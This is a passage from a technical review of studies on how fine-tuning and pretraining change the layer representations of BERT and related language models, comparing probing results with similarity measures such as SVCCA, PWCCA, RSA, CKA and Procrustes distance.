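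Each layer works on the altered output of the layers beneath it, so a gradual rise is expected even if every layer's parameters changed by the same amount. Hao and colleagues acknowledged this accumulation and used a restoration test to isolate each layer's own contribution. They reset one layer of the fine-tuned model to its pretrained parameters and measured how far the output of the last layer moved. Resetting any of layers 0 to 10 had little effect. Resetting an intermediate or late layer moved the output more, though apparently by an SVCCA distance of at most about 0.1.

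They concluded that fine-tuning changes the intermediate layers as well as the last ones, whereas Merchant and colleagues could freeze nearly all of BERT-base on MNLI without losing much performance. Restoration tests whether a layer's change affected the output of a model that was free to change everywhere, while freezing tests whether the model could have learned the task without that change. A layer's change can contribute in ordinary fine-tuning and still be unnecessary, because the layers above can learn to compensate when that layer is frozen. The two studies also used models of different sizes.

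Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison between pairs of fine-tuned models that differed only in seed. These models also differed more in the higher layers. The difference was clearest in the last layers for MNLI and SST-2, and from layer 13 onward for MRPC. So some of the change in the higher layers depends on the training run and isn't required by the task. When the models were fine-tuned on different datasets, layers 0 to 7 were similar in every pair. In the higher layers, two inference models were more similar to each other than a paraphrase model was to a sentiment model.

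The size of these distances is harder to interpret than their trend, because Hao and colleagues do not state how many vectors they compared or what distance unrelated representations would have. The trend matches the RSA results and Wu and colleagues' results with SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA.

### How the labels move apart

Merchant and colleagues mostly probed for properties that the model had not been fine-tuned on. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, examined the labels of the fine-tuning task itself. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from a 2-layer model to BERT-base, on part-of-speech tagging, dependency labelling, two preposition classification tasks, and sorting questions into 50 types. They trained two-layer classifiers on the frozen last layer before and after fine-tuning, and applied DirectProbe, their method for grouping labelled vectors into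 clusters that do not overlap.

In BERT-base, accuracy rose on all five tasks, from 93.4% to 95.7% for part of speech and from 74.5% to 81.1% for the semantic roles of prepositions. The only exception across all the models and tasks was BERT-small, an intermediate size, where accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1% on the functions of prepositions.

Fine-tuning changed the clusters more than the accuracies. In the smallest model, DirectProbe needed 3,936 clusters to separate the 17 part-of-speech tags before fine-tuning and only 20 afterwards, while the two-layer classifier's accuracy rose by less than a point. The classifier could already handle the complicated arrangement, so simplifying it helped little, though a linear probe might have gained more.

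Before fine-tuning, a linear classifier could separate BERT-base's vectors for all the training examples by tag, so BERT could have learned the task without rearranging them. Fine-tuning still increased the distance between each tag's cluster and the nearest other cluster. Zhou and Srikumar proposed that wider gaps allow more classifiers to separate the tags correctly, and that this improves accuracy on new text.

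If so, fine-tuning on a task that needs the labels close together should do harm. They tested this on the 40 functions of prepositions. The part-of-speech tagset gives all prepositions the same tag, so fine-tuning on it should push their vectors together. Predicting a preposition's semantic role, by contrast, is closely related to predicting its function.

| BERT-base fine-tuned on | Labels further from nearest neighbour | Labels closer | Average change in distance | Accuracy on preposition function (%) |
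|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | – | 87.8 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6 |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5 |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2 |

The accuracies follow the distances, as predicted. This supports the hypothesis, but four conditions are too few to establish it. Distances between clusters would also grow if all the vectors simply became longer. Zhou and Srikumar partly answered that objection by showing that the cluster centres moved in different directions and by different amounts.

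The loss of 4.5 points after part-of-speech tagging is larger than any in the edge-probe table, but it does not undermine the earlier finding. Zhou and Srikumar chose a task that conflicts with the property and probed only the last layer, so the probe could not use the lower layers. Their learning rate of 0.0003, ten times the rate Merchant and colleagues used for parsing, may also have enlarged the changes. In both studies, the effect on a property depended on how that property related to the fine-tuning task. Parsing helped phrase labels and hurt coreference and relations, much as part-of-speech tagging hurt the finer distinctions between prepositions.

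Zhou and Srikumar also measured how similar each layer was before and after fine-tuning by correlating the two sets of distances between all pairs of label clusters. This is much like RSA with labels in place of tokens. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers, so fine-tuning largely preserved the relative distances between labels. The clusters moved much less in the lower layers, and mostly in the same few directions.

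One of Zhou and Srikumar's results conflicts with the finding by Merchant and colleagues that RSA scores were almost unaffected by whether the text came from the training set. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between clusters separately on training and test data, then correlated the two sets of distances. For part of speech in BERT-base, fine-tuning lowered this correlation from 0.97 to 0.70. The test set's smaller size alone cannot explain the drop, because it was the same size before fine-tuning. The distance between two clusters depends on the few examples nearest the gap, and training may push those examples apart without affecting most of the 12.5 million token pairs used in RSA. The lowest correlation they reported, 0.44, was for the only case in which accuracy fell. They conjectured that keeping the training and test sets aligned would help fine-tuning, but did not test this.

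The three accounts are consistent on the main points. Fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, keeps much of their earlier arrangement, and moves the labels that the new task must distinguish farther apart. For the researcher's sentiment model, this suggests that part of speech will probably remain easy to read from layer 6, and that the last two or three layers are a better place to look for lost information.

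### Newer models and better controls

Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed that fine-tuning changes the last layers most, in BERT and many other models. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) compares the average activations of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on three text-classification datasets. Their cosine similarity is near 1 in the first layers and drops notably after layer 10, most steeply for news topics. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses CKA on four larger models and finds the most substantial changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

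The largest study is Billa's *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, including BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa. Billa measured change at seven depths with both Procrustes distance and linear CKA. In 189 of 190 runs with standard training, change increased towards the output, and the two measures agreed on the direction every time. By CKA, the final layer accounted for 41% of the total change across the seven depths in BERT-base and 57% in BERT-large. All the runs used self-supervised objectives, such as recovering hidden words or predicting whether one sentence follows another, rather than labelled tasks like MNLI.

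Merchant and colleagues had suggested that the layers closest to the output might change most because they receive the largest gradients and so the largest updates. Billa tested this by rescaling the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion. If large updates near the output were the only cause, the slope of change with depth should have dropped to zero. In BERT-base, the slope fell only from 0.265 to 0.238 for hidden-word prediction, and it rose from 0.546 to 0.668 for SimCSE, an objective that trains sentence vectors. In Pythia-160m, a model that predicts the next word, the slope fell to about zero or below on all four objectives.

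So update size does not explain the pattern in BERT, at least for these objectives. But the control does not remove another mechanical cause, which Hao and colleagues described. Even when every layer changes equally, the changes can accumulate on the way to the output. The flat profiles in Pythia-160m show that this does not happen in every network.

Probing results may carry over less well to encoders already fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) measures how well each layer retrieves matching concepts and finds that the last layer far outperforms the middle ones. Further fine-tuning makes the earlier layers worse at this retrieval. A probe that mixes all the layers of such a model would gain little from the lower ones.

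Sentence-level comparisons can also fail at the embedding layer, as *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) describes for RoBERTa. Before the first layer, the marker that opens the input has the same vector in every sentence, so centring turns the whole matrix into zeros. The CKA formula then becomes zero divided by zero, and in practice the score comes out near zero whatever the layer does. Researchers should leave the embedding layer out of any comparison based on this marker.

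None of these newer studies repeats the full combination of linguistic probes, a similarity measure and freezing on a new encoder fine-tuned for a labelled task. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) uses CKA and a classifier before and after fine-tuning, but on protein language models. The classifier labels each example by its ten nearest neighbours and has no trained parameters, so it avoids the problem of probes memorising.

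*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) is the closest counterpart for text. It combines CKA with freezing and some linear probes. Touchent and de la Clergerie worked with ModernBERT, a redesigned encoder that accepts inputs of 8,192 tokens where BERT accepts 512, and with its French counterpart. At this stage they continued pretraining on biomedical text rather than fine-tuning on a labelled task. They trained one model to recover hidden words throughout, and switched another to predicting the next word and then back. The second model performed better on later tasks.

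Both kinds of training changed the middle and upper layers heavily. Touchent and de la Clergerie trained a second hidden-word model with a different seed and found that this changed those layers heavily too. For each layer, they therefore divided the CKA difference between the two kinds of training by the difference between the two seeds. The ratio was close to 1 in the middle and upper layers, so the detour had no distinctive effect there. In layers 0 to 7 of 22, the ratio ranged from 5 to 44.

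Freezing layers during the detour confirmed that these low layers mattered. The detour raised the average F1 score on eight French tasks from 58.9 to 61.6, but only to 59.3 with layers 0 to 7 frozen, compared with 61.2 with layers 8 to 14 frozen. Touchent and de la Clergerie also copied the finished low layers into the hidden-word model and tested it with a linear probe. The probe's F1 score on one diagnosis task fell slightly, from 32.8 to 31.9, compared with 39.9 for the complete detour model. The benefit did not transfer because the upper layers had adapted to the low layers they were trained with.

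This was continued pretraining, not task fine-tuning, so it does not contradict the results on BERT. It does show that an uncorrected similarity score can mislead, since the layers that changed most were not the ones that mattered. Merchant and colleagues used RSA (not CKA, as Touchent and de la Clergerie report) to compare each fine-tuned model with its pretrained original. They did not compare it with a second fine-tuning run, so some of the change they found near the top may be the kind that a new seed alone would produce.

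## Following information across layers and through training

The fine-tuning experiments compared a layer with its fine-tuned version. The same two methods can also compare neighbouring layers of one model, layers of different models, or checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Researchers can use these comparisons to study at which layer, and how early in pretraining, a word's vector starts to reflect whether the word is a noun or a verb.

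### One architecture, three training objectives

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) studied how the training objective affects what each layer does. They trained small Transformers, with 6 layers and 512 numbers per token, on the same 5.8 million English sentences from a translation corpus. One model learned to translate the sentences into German, one to predict the next word, and one to recover hidden words, using BERT's mixture of blanks, random replacements and unchanged tokens. This last model is a masked language model like BERT, but BERT has at least twice as many layers and learned from much more text. For translation, they studied only the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence.

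Voita and colleagues ran 5,000 sentences through the models, which gave more than 100,000 tokens, and compared the layers using PWCCA. With 512 columns and that many rows, the mean squared correlation between unrelated layers would be only about 0.005, so chance matches should matter little. Changing the training objective made far more difference than changing the random seed. The translation model and the masked model were closer to each other than either was to the next-word model. Voita and colleagues suggested that this was because the first two use the whole sentence and have to represent the current word, while the next-word model uses only the words so far and has to represent the next one.

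They then compared each layer with the next one in the same model. The changes shrank steadily from bottom to top in the translation model, but not in the two language models, where some higher layers still altered the vectors a great deal. PWCCA could not show what those layers added or removed.

### Losing a word's identity and rebuilding it

To find out, Voita and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a token's vector and the token's identity, that is, how many bits the vector reveals about which token it stands for. This is hard to calculate for 512 continuous numbers, so they sorted the vectors into clusters first. They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and, at each layer, grouped the vectors into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre. The estimate is then

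$$I(W;C) = \sum_{w,c} p(w,c)\log_2\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

where $p(w,c)$ is the share of occurrences that are token $w$ and fall in cluster $c$. Suppose there are only two tokens, equally common, and two clusters. If each cluster contains just one of the tokens, the cluster reveals the token completely, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If each cluster is a 90–10 mixture, it is 0.53 bits, and if each is an even mixture, it is zero.

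Information about the current token fell from layer to layer in the next-word model and fell much less in the translation model. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, two stages that Voita and colleagues called context encoding and token reconstruction. The recovery is possible because self-attention brings in information from the surrounding words.

They also separately analyzed the positions where they had replaced the original token with a random one. From the lower to the higher layers of the masked language model, information about the replacement decreased and information about the original increased, as the task of predicting the original token requires.

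A token's identity may not be entirely lost in the middle layers. The clusters depend on which vectors lie close together, so they mostly reflect directions with high variance. The identity could survive in directions with lower variance, where a probe might still detect it, and become prominent again in the layers near the top.

Voita and colleagues acknowledged that mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, so they repeated the test with nearest neighbours. For each of 100 words, they collected 1,000 occurrences and added 9,000 occurrences of easily confused words, such as *are*, *was* and *were* for *is*. They checked how many of the vectors closest to each occurrence came from the same word, which would be about 10% by chance. The results closely matched the mutual-information curves, but both tests depend on distances and so share the weakness just described.

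The nearest-neighbour test can also track other properties. In the masked model, vectors that lay close together were more likely to share neighbouring words at layer 2 than at any other layer. Information about position faded in both language models but was still visible in the last layer of the translation encoder. For syntax, Voita and colleagues used CCG supertags, detailed word classes that also specify what a word combines with on its left and right. In the masked model, the supertag mattered less in the higher layers. The next-word model first built up the left part of the supertag, then lost it while forming the right part, which concerns words the model had not yet seen.

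Voita and colleagues applied PWCCA to selected groups of tokens, and the results supported the two-stage account. In the translation model, and in the lower layers of the next-word model, frequent tokens changed more from one layer to the next than rare ones. In the upper layers of the masked model, rare tokens changed more. They inferred that rebuilding a rare token's identity takes a larger change than rebuilding a frequent one's.

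Voita and colleagues also used PWCCA to measure how much each token influences the others. They blocked the other tokens from attending to it at one layer and measured how far those tokens' vectors moved. Rare tokens generally had the most influence, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. Voita and colleagues suspected that training on masked and replaced tokens teaches a model not to rely on a single word too early. To test this, they trained new translation and next-word models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, and the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared.

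### Why syntax is easiest to read in BERT's middle layers

Tenney and colleagues found that probes for different properties relied on layers at different depths in BERT. Part of speech came lowest, followed by phrase labels, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was the same in BERT-base and BERT-large, and the relative depths were similar. Probes for syntactic properties relied on a few layers, while those for proto-roles and relations between entities weighted all the layers almost evenly.

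This order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In one test sentence, a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs". Probes limited to BERT-base's lower layers labelled *toronto* as a place. Once the probes could use higher layers, which showed that Toronto was the thing being smoked, they labelled it as an organisation, meaning the team.

Voita and colleagues noted that in the BERT study, layers contribute more to each probe up to a certain depth and then contribute less. They proposed the two stages from their own study as the explanation. The lower and middle layers add context to each word, which makes syntax easier to read. The top layers have to recover a specific token, so they lose some of the general information about the word's role in the sentence and gain information about which word it is.

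The rise and fall they described was in the layer weights, which are an indirect measure. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, tested each layer separately with description-length probes. They measured compression, or how many times shorter the probe makes the code for the labels. They tested BERT-base and two models of the same size. XLNet predicts the words of a sentence in a random order, and ELECTRA learns to detect which words a second network has replaced. For dependency labels, the compression at selected layers of BERT and XLNet was:

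| Layer | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 5.99 | 5.01 |
| 3 | 10.75 | 13.18 |
| 6 | 14.45 | 14.13 |
| 8 | 15.25 | 13.30 |
| 10 | 13.17 | 11.63 |
| 12 | 11.06 | 7.26 |

BERT's compression peaks at layer 8 and falls by 27% by the last layer, so the rise and fall is not just an artefact of the layer weights. Fayyaz and colleagues cited Voita and colleagues to explain the drop. They suggested that ELECTRA is different because its main task, judging whether a word fits its context, is less superficial than recovering the word. ELECTRA's compression falls by only 16% from its best layer to its last, compared with 49% for XLNet. This is what the explanation predicts, but the three models differ in more than their objectives, so it isn't a controlled test like the one with three small Transformers.

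### XLNet's lower layers and BERT's upper layers

Probing also shows that linguistic information appears earlier in XLNet than in BERT. Compression for dependency labels reaches 13 at layer 3 in XLNet and at layer 5 in BERT, and it peaks two layers earlier in XLNet. Fayyaz and colleagues found that, averaged over depth, information was concentrated earliest in XLNet and latest in ELECTRA.

A year earlier, Wu and colleagues had found a similar mismatch without using labels. They ran several models on the same news text and measured how similar each layer was to every layer of the other models. Layers at the same relative depth usually matched best, as they did for BERT-base and BERT-large, but XLNet's lower layers were more similar to BERT's higher layers. The two models' attention weights showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues speculated that XLNet's random prediction order caused the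 mismatch.

Wu and colleagues also made the connection to probing themselves, citing their own unfinished work. There, BERT needed features mostly from its higher layers to achieve the best results on word-level and sentence-level tasks, while XLNet needed only its lower and middle layers. Fayyaz and colleagues do not cite Wu and colleagues, so their results are separate evidence for the same difference between the models.

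Both results show a shift in the same direction, but not clearly of the same size. A two-layer difference in the dependency peak is small for models with 12 layers, and would not by itself explain why XLNet's lower layers resemble BERT's upper ones. Another possible cause, which neither group tested, follows from the two-stage account. If BERT's top layers rebuild each token's identity, they may resemble XLNet's lower layers because both strongly reflect which word is present. A researcher could check this by computing the similarity across many occurrences of a single word, so that word identity could not contribute.

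Layer weights can mislead badly in comparisons like this because they depend partly on the length of each layer's vectors. Fayyaz and colleagues showed that the vectors in XLNet's embedding layer are far shorter than those in the layers above, so a probe has to give them a large weight just to use them. According to Fayyaz and colleagues, another group had concluded from such weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer for coreference. BERT's weights are less misleading because its vectors have similar lengths in every layer.

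Fayyaz and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on MNLI and used RSA to measure how much each layer had changed. BERT and ELECTRA changed mainly in their top layers, while XLNet changed drastically. Probing also showed a larger change in XLNet, where last-layer compression for dependency labels fell from 7.26 to 3.08, compared with a fall from 11.06 to 9.76 in BERT. Fayyaz and colleagues proposed that XLNet's upper layers are freer to change because they contain less specific linguistic information to begin with. The RSA result calls for some caution because it is based on cosine similarity, which a few oversized dimensions can dominate in both XLNet and BERT.

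### Comparing a language model with taggers as it learns

Saphra and Lopez followed information through training instead of through the layers. They trained a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next word in 227 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They examined the model after each of 50 passes through the text.

For each linguistic property, they trained a separate LSTM to predict the next word's tag instead of the next word. They then used SVCCA to compare the language model's layers, after each pass through the training data, with the matching layers of the trained tagger. If the language model learns to represent part of speech, its layers should become more similar to those of a part-of-speech tagger. Training the tagger requires labels, but the comparison can use any text.

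They used 0.64, the score they had measured between language models with different seeds, as the ceiling for these scores. For a floor, they trained taggers on shuffled labels. These taggers were still somewhat similar to the language model, probably because both networks had learned from the structure of the same kind of text.

In the recurrent layers, the coarse part-of-speech tagger was the most similar to the language model. The topic tagger, which predicted the Wikipedia article a word came from, was the least similar and took longest to settle. Its similarity was below the shuffled-label baseline early in training and rose later. In the first recurrent layer, similarity to every tagger fell at first and then recovered. In the embedding layer, it declined as the embeddings became more specialised for predicting words.

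Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learns part of speech before topic, but the rest of the ranking is less certain. They trained the coarse part-of-speech tagger on articles from the language model's training text, but the semantic taggers on a different corpus. When they switched to taggers that label the current word instead of the next one, coarse part of speech no longer consistently ranked highest.

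They also trained ordinary probes on the language model after each pass. The probes' accuracy barely changed, although the language model was still improving and SVCCA showed that its representations were changing. They concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. Probing also took days, while SVCCA took hours, because every layer needed a new probe after every pass.

The curves may also be flat because the measurements started late. Each update used 1,400 tokens (40 sequences of 35), so the model had received about 162,000 updates before Saphra and Lopez first measured it. If it learned to encode part of speech during the first pass, their probes would have missed the rise.

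### Do probes show how BERT learns?

Later work on BERT supports this explanation. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) began with MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT-base models trained from different seeds. Five of the runs come with checkpoints covering 2 million training steps (parameter updates). But the first checkpoint after the untrained model is at step 20,000, and by then many probe scores were already close to their final values. So they retrained the early part of each run and saved 29 more checkpoints per run. They then trained probes for nine tasks on all 290 checkpoints.

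F1 scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Part of speech and topic reached over 90% of their final scores in about that time. Dependencies and coreference levelled off near step 100,000, while named entities kept improving after that. Sentiment and natural language inference improved again after step 100,000. According to Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, BERT had seen only about 133 million tokens by step 10,000, or 0.5% of the full training.

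Saphra and Lopez's conclusion was therefore too broad, because probes can show how a model learns if the checkpoints start early enough. BERT has a different architecture, so its early rise does not prove that their LSTM had a similar one, but their measurements began after 162,000 updates and would have missed it.

They were right that a flat probe score can hide continuing change. To detect such change, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the weights of the probes as well as their scores. A linear probe for a task with $c$ labels has a weight matrix $\theta$ with 768 rows and $c$ columns. The columns span a subspace, which contains the directions in BERT's vectors that the probe uses. For two probes $A$ and $B$, they computed orthonormal bases $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ for these subspaces and converted the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $Q_A^\top Q_B$ into angles,

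$$\phi_i = \arccos \sigma_i.$$

An angle of 0° means that the probes share a direction completely, and 90° means that they share nothing.

Subspace angles are calculated in the same way as canonical correlations, but from the probes' weights instead of the words' vectors. CCA requires matching rows, whereas subspace angles require matching columns, so the probes can come from different texts. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues chose the angles over SVCCA and PWCCA because they wanted to compare tasks with different datasets.

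During the steep rise in F1, the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. Late in training, long after most of the scores had flattened, they were still turning by 5° to 20°. The code for part-of-speech labels also kept getting shorter after F1 stopped improving. Some of each angle could come from training the probes, because two probes for the same checkpoint can have slightly different weights. Some could also come from a rotation of BERT's whole space that leaves all the information intact. CCA ignores such a rotation, so running it on the same pair of checkpoints would help distinguish a rotation from a real change in content.

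The angles between models with different seeds were consistently above 80°. Large angles are expected even if the models contain the same information, because their columns do not correspond. Two random 17-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space typically have angles of a little over 80°. The angles are therefore weak evidence of how similar two seeds are, although Müller-Eberstein and colleagues took them as a sign that the initial random weights strongly affect how a model represents a task. Comparing seeds requires a measure that allows for differently arranged columns.

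The probes' layer weights also changed during BERT's training. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the probes for every task relied mostly on the lower half of the model. Their weights shifted to higher layers until about step 10,000, then gradually separated by task until about step 500,000. By then syntax had settled in the middle layers, topic lower down, and sentiment and inference higher up. The layer order that Tenney and colleagues described therefore appeared only late in training, and a probe on an early checkpoint would place syntax in different layers.

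Average scores can hide what a model is still learning. Among the parts of speech, scores for nouns kept improving after those for the other classes had levelled off. Among named entities, scores for people and organisations improved late, while those for times and numbers settled early. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggested that the model learns small, closed classes such as pronouns quickly, but needs much more text to learn about the many people and organisations.

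### The same measurements on newer models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied these probes and subspace angles to Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word. They covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Saphra and Müller-Eberstein were both among the co-authors. Probe scores began to improve around step 1,000 and were mostly stable by step 10,000. The trajectories of the scores were almost identical across model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99.

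Van der Wal and colleagues noted that these phases occur at the same time as in BERT, which is true if time is measured in training steps but not in amount of text. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so by step 10,000 it had seen about 20 billion tokens, roughly 150 times as many as BERT had at that step by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' count. The number of updates may therefore matter more for these phases than the amount of text.

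In Pythia, the angles roughly followed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They peaked near step 2,000 and then declined to about 20°. A representation may therefore appear to settle late in training partly because the updates have become smaller. In BERT, the angles followed the learning rate less closely, and some of the larger ones occurred while the learning rate was low.

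Checkpoint studies need the untrained model as a baseline. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes on BERT at step 0 already scored above 60% for part of speech and coreference, probably by memorising each word's random but fixed vector. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports an even stronger effect on three groups of number tasks, with probes on an untrained model scoring between 0.86 and 0.89. On those tasks, a score of 0.9 at the end of training would be almost no evidence that the model had learned to compare numbers.

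*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that probes for a word's lemma, or dictionary form, were more accurate early in training than at the end in two models with about 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Pythia. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real labels and on random ones, increased over the same period. In Pythia, lemma accuracy also fell in deeper layers, much as information about word identity did in the small next-word model that Voita and colleagues trained. Accuracy on inflection, such as singular or plural, stayed high throughout.

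Where each property settles in the layers may depend on the type of model. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) finds that, in models trained on speech, the best layer for each property emerges between steps 10,000 and 50,000 and then hardly moves. In BERT, the tasks were still separating at step 500,000.

None of these probes can show when a model begins to use what it has learned. To study this, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders in *Crosscoding Through Time*. Crosscoders are networks that learn one shared set of features for several checkpoints. They estimated how much each feature affected the model's performance on a task at each checkpoint. Their method can detect when a feature emerges, whether it persists, and when the model stops using it. Researchers could apply it to BERT's checkpoints to test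 whether the part-of-speech information that probes find by step 10,000 already affects which words the model predicts.

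## Which similarity measure tracks what probes find

The studies of fine-tuning and training used RSA, SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA, and seldom gave much reason for the choice. A researcher comparing two versions of layer 6 would ideally have a similarity score that drops when probe accuracy has changed a lot and stays about the same when the differences don't affect any probe. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared several measures on BERT by this standard. PWCCA was very sensitive to differences that hardly affected the probes, CKA failed to detect losses of information that made the probes much less accurate, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

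### Two seeds can look further apart than distant layers

Ding and colleagues took pairs of BERT-base models pretrained from different seeds and ran MNLI sentences through both. They measured the distance from every layer of one model to every layer of both models, and averaged the results over five pairs. For PWCCA and CKA, the distance is one minus the similarity. Probe accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed, so they expected layer 7 of one model to be close to layer 7 of the other.

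According to PWCCA, the layer-7 representations of two models with different seeds were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to layer 7 of the other model than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own. With Procrustes distance, two layers of one model had to be four or five layers apart before they differed more than the same layer did between seeds.

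Ding and colleagues suggested that the random seed adds noise mainly to unimportant principal components, while adjacent layers of a single model tend to preserve those components. CCA ignores the size of a component, so this noise greatly lowers the measured similarity between models with different seeds. PWCCA's weights reduce this problem but evidently don't remove it.

### Deleting components until the probe fails

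In the opposite test, they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe for sentiment (SST-2) on what was left. For each measure, they recorded how much they had to delete before the distance from the intact layer exceeded the average distance between two seeds. Before any deletion, the probe on BERT's last layer had 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

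| Measure | Components deleted at the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

When CKA reached its threshold, only about 23 of the 768 components remained, and the probe had lost 17 of its 30 points above chance. By CKA alone, a slightly less damaged layer would have looked no more different from the original than the same layer from another training run.

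The measures' formulas explain this order. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of component $i$, and suppose that only the largest $k$ of $p$ components remain. Comparing the damaged layer with the intact one then gives

$$\bar\rho = \frac{k}{p}, \qquad \rho_{\mathrm{PW}} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sqrt{\lambda_i}}{\sum_{i}\sqrt{\lambda_i}}, \qquad d^2 = 2 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i}\lambda_i}}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i}\lambda_i^2}}.$$

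Plain CCA depends on the number of surviving directions, PWCCA roughly on the sum of their standard deviations, Procrustes distance on their variances, and CKA on their squared variances. Suppose the variances fall off as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and 23 of 768 directions survive. The mean canonical correlation is 0.03, PWCCA is about 0.15, and the Procrustes distance is 0.75, about half its maximum, while CKA is still 0.99.

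(The formula for $\bar\rho$ divides by the width of the intact layer. Dividing by the smaller width, which is the usual convention, would give a perfect score of 1 however much was deleted, because everything that survives is also in the original.)

### Rank correlations with probe accuracy

Beyond these two tests, Ding and colleagues collected larger sets of representations and took the one with the highest probe accuracy as the reference. They computed every other representation's distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy, then checked whether the two quantities ranked the representations in the same order.

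One set contained all 12 layers of ten BERT-base models with different seeds. The probes for this set were trained on SST-2 and on QNLI, which involves judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Another set contained 14 versions of a layer from each of the ten models, each with 0 to 767 components deleted. The table gives Spearman correlations, where 1 means identical rankings. Its last three rows cover the accuracy of whole fine-tuned models on unfamiliar data.

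| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | QNLI probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | SST-2 probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | SST-2 probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonymy test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

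CKA tracks probe results best when depth varies, and PWCCA tracks them best when components are missing. Procrustes distance is within 0.02 of the best measure in all three probe rows, which is the main reason to use it.

The high correlations in those rows are less impressive than they look. Probe accuracy changes a lot with depth, so any measure that grows with the number of layers between two representations will correlate well with differences in accuracy. Likewise, deleting more components both lowers accuracy and increases distance. The researcher instead needs to compare two versions of the same layer, which may differ only slightly. The results are also only indirect evidence about part of speech, because the probes tested sentiment and question answering.

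It is also unclear whether PWCCA does better than plain CCA. Ding and colleagues write in the main text that PWCCA performs far better, but in the layer-by-layer results in their appendix, plain CCA has a correlation of 0.85 with the QNLI probe and PWCCA has 0.76. PWCCA is ahead in the deletion test, at 0.96 against 0.81 for the last layer. The p-values printed beside plain CCA's layer-by-layer results are 1, which makes no sense for such strong correlations and suggests a reversed sign somewhere, so I would not rely on those figures.

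### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

For the HANS row, Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT-base, which McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI, each with a different random seed. The copies perform similarly on ordinary MNLI examples, but their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS sentence pairs that share most of their words even though one sentence does not follow from the other.

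Ding and colleagues computed the distances only from ordinary MNLI sentences, but they still correlated with accuracy on HANS. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that looked like a fault in the layer-7 test therefore reflects real differences in behaviour. The correlations were strongest in the middle of the network, at about 0.65 in layer 7 for all three measures. In layer 12, the correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA and only 0.19 for CKA. Bootstrap intervals in the appendix show clear differences between the measures only from layer 8 upwards.

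The antonymy and numerical tests used 100 smaller BERTs, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. No similarity measure did well on either test. Ding and colleagues suggested that this was because these models differed less in accuracy than the ones tested on HANS, or because variation from two kinds of seed is harder to account for.

A weak correlation doesn't always mean the similarity measure is flawed. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that two models can behave alike and still have dissimilar representations. Ding and colleagues also expected correlations well below 1, because each test covers one behaviour, while a similarity score should respond to every important difference. They acknowledged examining only a few behaviours and kinds of variation. But they rejected defining similarity by a few probes, because models with similar probe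 accuracy often differed widely on unfamiliar data.

### Are differences between seeds large or small?

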